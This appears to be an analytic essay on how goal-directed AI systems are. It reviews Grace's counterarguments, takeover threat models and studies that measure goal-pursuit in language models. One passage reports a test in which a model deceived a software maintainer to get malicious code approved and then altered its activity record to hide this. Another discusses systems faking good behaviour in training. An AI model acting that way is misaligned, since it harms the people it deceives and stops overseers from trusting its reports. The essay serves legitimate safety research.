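### The forces that produce goals

Grace accepts that there is pressure to build goal-directed AI, because people want to hand a system an objective and have it work out the strategy. But if maximisers are hard to use without doing damage, customers have a reason to prefer something weaker. She notes that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways. She expects the market to favour a level of agency that gets users most of what they want without side effects that outweigh the benefits. That level is probably higher than is best for society, because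 some of the harm falls on people other than the users.

Grace had earlier argued that coherence arguments imply a force towards goal-directed behaviour, which she defined as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. She thought the force probably doesn't exist for a system with no goal-directedness at all. Once a system has some, the force might be substantial straight away, or it might stay weak until the system is very close to maximally goal-directed. Shah agreed that its strength was unclear.

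A system that tries to become more coherent may also fail. In Grace's example, a creature prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices an inconsistency about oranges and pears and corrects it by valuing them equally. Its preferences are still circular, because it now likes bananas, oranges and pears equally but still prefers apples to bananas and pears to apples. Grace suspects such useless corrections are rarer than helpful ones, but doesn't know.

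She also argues more broadly that all these forces are presumably finite in strength. How fast they would make a given system more goal-directed, and how goal-directed a system has to be to cause a disaster, are empirical questions. A rock falls short of that level and a perfect maximiser might exceed it, but the range between them is very wide. Showing that a force exists doesn't tell us whether it will push any system past that unknown level by a given date. Similarly, someone who knows that a follower is moving towards a target still needs *r* and *v* to work out whether it will catch up.

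### Replies to Grace

One reply, *Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments*, accepts that pseudo-agents are possible but expects them to be only a first generation. On this view, the dangerous systems will be those that became superintelligent by repeatedly redesigning themselves. We don't need to check whether each change makes a system more coherent, because many changes could follow quickly. Unless the system gets stuck in a cycle, it will reach a fixed point, where it sees no easy improvement left. It must then look coherent to itself and, because it is smarter than people, to them too.

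A weak agent can also be a fixed point, which is a problem for this argument. The tidying machine is already at one because it never changes itself. The argument works better for systems that look for flaws in their own reasoning and are good at correcting them, but Grace is partly asking whether developers will build such systems. The reply partly concedes this. If a large economy of pseudo-agents designs the next generation, trust and reliability may matter more than coherence and push towards less agency. *Cruxes* considers this more likely if AI improves slowly.

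It relies less on short time horizons, because it predicts that any long-term elements in a system's goals will grow as the system modifies itself.

The alignment researcher Nate Soares wrote on Twitter that narrow systems that don't optimise can exist, but they won't matter. Presumably he means that a few strong agents would determine what happens, no matter how many weak ones there were. This is a serious point, since a thousand harmless tidying machines would do nothing to stop one dangerous system. But it assumes that the strong agents would have enough of an advantage to prevail. Grace imagines a world where a few systems are at least as agentic as humans but make up only a small part of the economy. Whether they could overpower everyone else would depend partly on how much of the world's thinking they did.

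Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, argue that existing work answers Grace's objections or that a slightly different version of the risk argument avoids them. They think that even if slightly superhuman systems did best by working within society, AI would eventually become capable enough for a single system to take over. A reader objected that the level of capability needed will keep rising, because people will get better at controlling AI as they gain experience and may be able to use some AI systems to keep others in check.

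This dispute has the same form as the chase along a line. Suppose each year people close a fixed fraction of the gap between what AI systems can do and what people can control. If AI capabilities grow by the same amount each year, the gap settles at a constant size, which might be small enough to be safe, but if they grow by the same percentage, the gap keeps growing. Whether weak goals would stay harmless therefore depends partly on how quickly everything else changes.

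### Grades, thresholds and changed circumstances

One way to deal with faint goals is to ask how strongly a system pursues a goal instead of whether it has one. This fits MEG, and we don't have to explain why 0.55 should count when 0.54 doesn't. But the scale could measure strength per decision, total evidence, effect on the world or the number of routes a system can find, and these rank systems differently. The weak mouse ranks above the roulette wheel on strength per decision but below it on total evidence. A scale also leaves the loaded die with a faint goal of landing on six, which we wanted to avoid.

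Another option is to set a threshold that suits the purpose. Airlines require better eyesight from pilots than licensing offices require from drivers, and neither has to decide when a person really becomes short-sighted. A biologist might call any bacterium that swims towards food goal-directed, while a safety inspector might reserve the term for systems that will work around a locked door. The drawback is that the same system can have a goal by one person's threshold and not by another's.

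Using different thresholds for what counts as a goal is harmless until someone combines claims that depend on them. Shah makes a related point about attributing goals whenever they provide the best explanation. Many people without technical training can best understand a laptop as wanting something, but they needn't worry that it will take over the world, because the threshold for danger is far higher. If Grace is right, the argument for AI risk may make the mistake of combining the two, using a low threshold to show that goals are likely and a high one to show that they are dangerous. Nobody knows where the threshold for danger lies. And if we define a goal as whatever is strong enough to be dangerous, we are again using the word to mean power.

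The remaining option is to require that the behaviour would change if the circumstances did, in a way that still favoured the same outcome, however weakly. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that tests of this kind, which Kenton and colleagues use, might separate true goals from spurious ones. The weak mouse passes, because if an experimenter moves the cheese from left to right, the mouse switches from going left 55% of the time to going right 55% of the time. The roulette wheel fails, because it still lands on red 18 times in 37 if the casino changes its rules to make money on red. The casino's owner passes, because he or she would soon replace the wheel or change the bets again, and so does the slow follower, because it turns round when its target does.

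This seems the best of the three for deciding whether something has a goal at all, because it excludes the die and the wheel without excluding systems for being weak, slow or unlucky. But applying it can take many trials or a long wait. To have an 80% chance of detecting the weak mouse's change of direction at the usual 5% significance level, an experimenter would need about 390 trials with the cheese on each side. For a mouse that goes the right way with probability 0.501, it would take nearly a million. Slow systems need a long observation period, because a week after its target jumps to a new place, the follower with *r* = 0.01 has covered only 7% of the distance.

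The test is also a poor guide to danger. The tidying machine might fail it as soon as someone moved the kitchen, but a similar machine that traded shares could do a lot of damage before anything changed enough to make it fail. A safety inspector would therefore have to look at such systems whether or not they had goals.

The mouse at 0.501 does pass, so a few extremely faint goals still count. It makes sense to accept them and then grade them by strength, since "this mouse wants cheese, but hardly at all" is a good description of an animal that responds to where the cheese is, even though the response almost never makes a difference.

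## How goal-directed are current AI systems?

An experimenter can put the same AI system in the same situation hundreds of times, then change one detail and repeat the test, which is impossible with a person or an evolving population of moths. Testing for goals that only weakly affect behavior would take months with a mouse but may take an afternoon with a language model. The main drawback is that developers replace models so quickly that published results often describe systems few people still use.

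### From predicting text to pursuing a task

Most language models start as predictors. Developers train a network on a huge amount of text, adjusting it to give a higher probability to the word that came next. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue that a model trained only this way isn't goal-directed. By their definition, a goal-directed system prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal, as a chess program prefers winning to losing. A pure predictor has no such preference, because the data alone determine the best prediction.

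Bengio and colleagues make the same point about classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. Suppose 10% of the scans with a certain kind of shadow show a disease. If training rewards a classifier for the logarithm of the probability it gives the correct answer, its best answer for such a scan is 10%. If the designers count every case of disease twice, the best answer rises to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.9), or about 18%. The evidence is the same, so the extra eight points come from the designers' decision to favour one answer. Bengio and colleagues say a classifier weighted like this does have a preference.

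The program has a preference only in a thin sense, since it does nothing to bring about any state of the world. Bengio and colleagues don't call such a program an agent. They think an agent needs intelligence and affordances (the actions open to it) as well as preferences, and that all three come in degrees.

Developers usually train a language model further before releasing it. Without this training, a model asked how to fix a dripping tap may respond with three more questions about taps, because web pages often list questions together. Instruction tuning trains the model on examples of requests followed by suitable answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Bengio and colleagues hold that these steps typically make the model goal-directed.

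The change can be gradual. In a common version of this training, the model pays a penalty for departing from its earlier predictions, and the best policy is

P(*y*) ∝ P<sub>0</sub>(*y*) *e*<sup>*r*(*y*)/λ</sup>,

where P<sub>0</sub>(*y*) is the probability of answer *y* before the training, *r*(*y*) is its reward and λ is the size of the penalty. Suppose two answers were equally likely and now have rewards of +1 and −1. If λ is enormous, they stay almost equally likely. If λ is 1.44, the better answer has a probability of 0.8, just like the mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. As λ shrinks towards zero, the model nearly always gives the better answer.

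An untuned predictor can also be part of a goal-directed system. A programmer can write a goal into the prompt, have the model predict what a person with that goal would do next, carry out the predicted action, and add the result to the prompt. The whole system pursues the goal, though the goal is in the prompt and not in the network. If the prompt contained the opposite goal, the same network would predict actions that work against the earlier ones.

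### A library that talks

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) argue in *Transforming Agency* that language models aren't autonomous agents because they don't meet the conditions for minimal agency, which a bacterium arguably does. They argue that a language model isn't produced by its own activity, or even directly affected by it, and that it doesn't generate its own norms or goals. It also partly fails the requirement to be the source of its interactions, because it doesn't itself start and sustain them. They describe ChatGPT as an "interlocutor automaton", or a library that talks, which can take part in purposeful tasks without having purposes of its own.

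This conflicts with Bengio and colleagues' account less than it seems. A tuned model can favour some outcomes over others even though it got this preference from the people who rated its answers. Similarly, breeders gave sheepdogs a taste for herding, and we still consider herding the dog's goal. Barandiaran and Almendros could reply that a dog has a living body with needs of its own, and their case rests mostly on this difference.

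It is less clear that a model fails their other conditions once it has tools. An agent that checks a mailbox every hour and decides whether to write to someone starts more exchanges than a chatbot does. The notes it saves affect what it does later, and in reinforcement learning its own outputs help determine how its network changes. It still doesn't build or repair the machines it runs on.

How flexibly a system pursues a goal matters more for predicting its behavior than where the goal came from. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) recounts a cybersecurity test that the UK's AI Security Institute ran on Mythos 5, a model Anthropic had not yet released. While working on its task, the model looked up the people who maintained a piece of software, invented several identities, and tried to talk one maintainer into approving malicious code. When challenged,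 it altered the record of its earlier activity to look harmless. Fourie treats this as anecdotal evidence of instrumental goals. The behavior is hard to describe without mentioning a goal, but one episode can't show how reliably a system behaves this way.

### Do models use the abilities they have?

A system may fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Measures such as MEG don't separate the two. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to do so by defining goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their score is

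GD = (*R* − *R*<sub>0</sub>) / (*R*\* − *R*<sub>0</sub>),

where *R* is the model's average result, *R*<sub>0</sub> is the average result of acting at random, and *R*\* is the best average result the model could get with its actual abilities. A score of 1 means that it uses its abilities fully, and 0 means that it does no better than chance.

Estimating *R*\* is the hard part. In one task, a model has three to five blocks, each 5 to 10 centimetres high, and has to build the tallest tower it can from two of them. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading has a random error, typically about 10% of the block's height. For an 8-centimetre block, averaging sixteen readings reduces the typical error from 0.8 centimetres to 0.2.

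Everitt and colleagues first asked each model only to estimate the height of a block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 attempts at the tower task, adding one of these errors to each block's true height and choosing the two that looked tallest. The simulation shows how well the model would do if it measured as carefully for the tower as it did when measuring was its only task.

With four blocks, a random pair averages 15 centimetres and the tallest pair 17. Suppose the simulated towers average 16.8 centimetres and the model's real ones average 16.2. Then GD = (16.2 − 15)/(16.8 − 15), or about 0.67. A model that measures badly might have simulated towers that average only 16 centimetres, but it still scores 1 if its real towers average 16 too.

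There were three other tasks. In one, the model had to divide blocks of known height into two towers as close in height as possible. In another, it also had to build the towers, while a fifth of its actions went wrong at random and excerpts from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted it. The last task combined everything, so the model had to measure the blocks too. Everitt and colleagues ran three Gemini models, three GPT models and two Claude models 30 times each on every task.

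Most of the models fell short of 1 on at least some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, followed by Gemini 1.5 Pro. Even the top two seemed to fall somewhat short on the tasks that involved measuring, but the results were too uncertain to confirm this. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement, but did no better than the other models when they also had to work out the arrangement, which lowered their scores. The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, so the score seems to reflect something fairly stable about each model.

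The most common fault was measuring too little. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and built a poor tower without doing so. In another, it measured the two most promising blocks four times each and built the best tower possible.

Long conversations can make language models less accurate, but that doesn't fully explain these results. When the researchers led the Gemini models through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation, the models generally did better than when they had to organise the steps themselves. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, its towers fell well short of what the simulation predicted.

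The score is accurate only if the model tries hard on the simple jobs. If it also takes too few readings when measuring is all it has to do, *R*\* comes out too low and the model looks more goal-directed than it is. A low score may also reflect a competing goal rather than weak goal-directedness, since developers sometimes train models to keep their answers short. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge both problems and say they measured only how far the models pursued the goal in the prompt.

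### A language model in a maze

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied one model's behaviour and internal activity together. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, a text map of a square grid and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. The model tried each of 300 grids ten times. The grids had sides of 7 to 15 squares and ranged from completely open to full mazes.

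The model chose an optimal move 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% of the time on the largest. Arghal and colleagues then rotated each grid, reflected it in two ways, or swapped the start with the goal. These changes don't affect the length of the shortest route, and none made a statistically significant difference to the model's performance. The cheese-seeking agent, which kept going to the corner, lacked this sort of flexibility.

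Other changes did affect the model. When a locked door blocked the route, it fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its few mistakes were moves towards the key. In grids with two equally short routes, one of which had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key 67% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

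The researchers then trained probes on the model's internal activity. The best probe correctly classified about 70% of the squares as wall, open space, goal or the model's own position. Its predictions for the goal and the model's position were less than two squares off on average, even on the largest grids, but it often missed walls. A simpler, linear probe classified only 39% of squares correctly on grids where the best probe reached 76%.

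The researchers used this blurry map to check whether the model's mistakes fit its own representation of the grid. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map.

| Density of walls | Moves that were right on the real grid | Moves that were right on the decoded map | Mistakes that were right on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (open) | 100% | 95% | no mistakes |
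| 0.2 | 95% | 89% | 88% |
| 0.4 | 89% | 90% | 82% |
| 0.6 | 87% | 80% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 84% | 75% | 48% |
| 1 (full maze) | 67% | 66% | 37% |

Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This may be right, but some of the mistaken moves probably match the decoded map by chance. On a nearly open grid, two of the four moves often lead towards the goal, so a mistaken move has a good chance of fitting a slightly wrong map. In a full maze, where usually only one move is right, the decoded map accounts for just over a third of the mistakes.

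The model writes out its reasoning before choosing a move. The map that probes decoded from the model was 75% accurate before this reasoning and 60% accurate after it. A probe's accuracy at predicting the next move rose from 42% to 66%, compared with 25% for guessing. The probe predicted sequences of five or more moves better before the reasoning, but even then it got all five right only 7% of the time. The model apparently starts with a rough map and a vague plan, and ends with a clearer choice of next move.

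Finding a map in a network doesn't show that the network uses it. To test whether the model used its map, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of its internal activity with activity from a grid where the goal or the model was somewhere else. Changing a single layer at the places where the probes had read the map didn't affect the model's moves. The moves changed only when the researchers altered all the layers at once, either at the text of the grid or just before the move.

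### Consistent errors and scattered ones

A system that reliably pursues the wrong goal should keep making the same kind of error, whereas a muddled one should make a different error each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this idea to study how language models fail. They split a model's average error into bias, which is the same in every attempt, and variance, which differs between attempts. They call the share due to variance the model's incoherence:

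incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

Suppose the right answer to a question is 100. A model that always answers 110 has an average squared error of 100, all of it from bias, so its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half has the same average squared error, but its answers average 100, so all of the error comes from variance and its incoherence is 1.

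Hägele and colleagues found that the longer models spent reasoning and acting, the more incoherent their errors were. The effect of model size varied between experiments, but in several, larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones. The researchers therefore expect failures on long, hard tasks to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

This is useful evidence about reliability, but incoherence is the share of error due to variance, so it doesn't measure how large the error is. If a small model has a squared bias of 90 and a variance of 10, its incoherence is 10%. If a larger model has a squared bias of 5 and a variance of 5, its incoherence is 50%, even though it is more accurate and more consistent.

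A stable goal can also produce scattered errors. For example, a mouse that hates cheese might be put in a maze with four arms, one of which holds cheese. It always avoids that arm and picks one of the others at random. If we score the maze by writing 1 for the arm it enters and 0 for the rest, and count the cheese arm as correct, a third of its error is variance, even though its goal never changes. Bias doesn't require a goal either, since a model that has learned a wrong date will repeat it every time without trying to achieve anything.

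### What time horizons measure

The best-known evidence that AI systems can carry out long tasks comes from METR, an organisation that tests them. METR estimates a system's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the system completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, though a correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May it estimated 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. It said its June results for GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust.

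A time horizon measures sustained competence. A system that fails a ten-hour task may have lacked a skill, or it may have had the skill and not used it, as the models did when they measured each block too few times. Task length is also based on how long a person would take. A program might need only minutes to translate a long manual that would take a translator a week, so it wouldn't have to pursue a goal for a week.

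Horizons can also grow a lot without any change in a system's goals. Suppose a system has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every hour of work. A 16-hour horizon then means a 4.2% chance per hour, and halving that to 2.1% doubles the horizon to 32 hours. A longer horizon is still some evidence of persistence, because few long tasks go smoothly and a system that can't recover from setbacks will rarely finish them.

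### Clean and messy goals

Carlsmith's report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training draws a distinction that helps make sense of these results. A system with clean goal-directedness has something like a slot for a goal and a separate engine that works out how to achieve whatever goal is in the slot. In a system with messy goal-directedness, the apparent pursuit of a goal comes from a tangle of rules of thumb, impulses and desires that different situations trigger. It may be impossible to separate such a system's goals from its beliefs and skills.

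Carlsmith connects messiness with the brittle, "sphexish" behaviour that people attribute to the digger wasp. He thinks sphexishness is a spectrum, with humans probably somewhere in the middle. People can plan for a task they have only just heard about, but they also take a cookie because they walked past the jar. As with a rat's habits, a bond trader's instincts may serve her well in a familiar market and badly in a different one.

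GPT-OSS-20B looks messy in this sense. It could plan a detour to fetch a key it needed, but it was also drawn to a key that had no use. Likewise, the models in the block experiments understood that they needed good measurements, but they measured carefully mainly when measuring was their whole task.

If goals and abilities mix like this, it is hard to measure one separately from the other. Carlsmith imagines two equally capable people who take jobs on a factory farm. One loves the work. The other loves animals and wants to give his wages to animal charities, but his compassion makes him worse at the job even though he tries his best. Everitt and colleagues assume that a model's ability to measure blocks is available in any task, but careful measuring may instead be a habit triggered by a request to measure. If so, the missing readings in the tower task would show that the habit is narrow,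 not necessarily that the model was holding back.

Carlsmith points out that a system can have messy goals and still seek power, as people do. But he thinks a system that behaved well only as part of a long-term plan to gain power might need cleaner goals than a helpful assistant does, because it would have to be ready to drop its good habits when the plan required it. This fits Grace's objection that different steps of the argument for AI risk need different strengths of goal-directedness.

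### A gap or a spread?

The contrast between narrow systems and agents combines two differences, and current AI systems show that one can occur without the other.

| System | Does it favour some outcomes? | Can it act and see the results? | Does it handle many kinds of task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan classifier with equal weights | No | No | No |
| Chess program | Yes | Yes, on the board | No |
| Model trained only to predict text | No, according to Bengio and colleagues | No | Yes |
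| Tuned chatbot | Yes | Mostly through the user's replies | Yes |
| Tuned model with tools | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The chess program is clearly directed at winning despite being narrow, whereas the broader text predictor has no goal. Bengio and colleagues discuss making agents safer by keeping them narrow, as with self-driving cars, because a system with little knowledge outside its field is less likely to escape control.

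Several writers still draw a line between agents and other systems. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, requires an agent to measurably affect its environment, pursue goals through multi-step plans, and keep track of the state of its environment between interactions. This excludes basic chatbots and systems that treat every input afresh. Bent then grades the systems that qualify on five scales, including autonomy and how well they learn. But a developer could make a chatbot meet Bent's definition by giving it a memory and a web browser, so the line can separate two versions of the same model.

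*The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) listed 67 systems at the end of 2024. It excluded systems without meaningfully more agency than ChatGPT-4o, which could already search the web, and systems that could do only a narrow range of tasks. These criteria were sensible for making a list, but the list can't show whether there is a natural gap between agents and other systems, because it leaves out the systems that would have been near the edge of that gap.

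The available evidence seems to show differences of degree rather than a sharp line. Reinforcement learning can shift a model's preferences by any amount, and models differ in how fully they use their abilities. But the evidence is thin, because Everitt and colleagues tested eight models on tasks with blocks, and Arghal and colleagues tested one on tasks with grids. Everitt and colleagues say that establishing goal-directedness as a measurable property would ideally take hundreds of tasks in dozens of fields.

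Prompts and tools can greatly change how goal-directed a model is. Suppose a model writes a working program 30% of the time. If the software around it runs each program, reports any failure and lets the model try again, up to a limit of five attempts, the chance of success rises to 83% (1 − 0.7⁵, if the attempts are independent). The model is the same, but the system now keeps going after a failure, and a programmer could make it more persistent by raising the limit to fifty.
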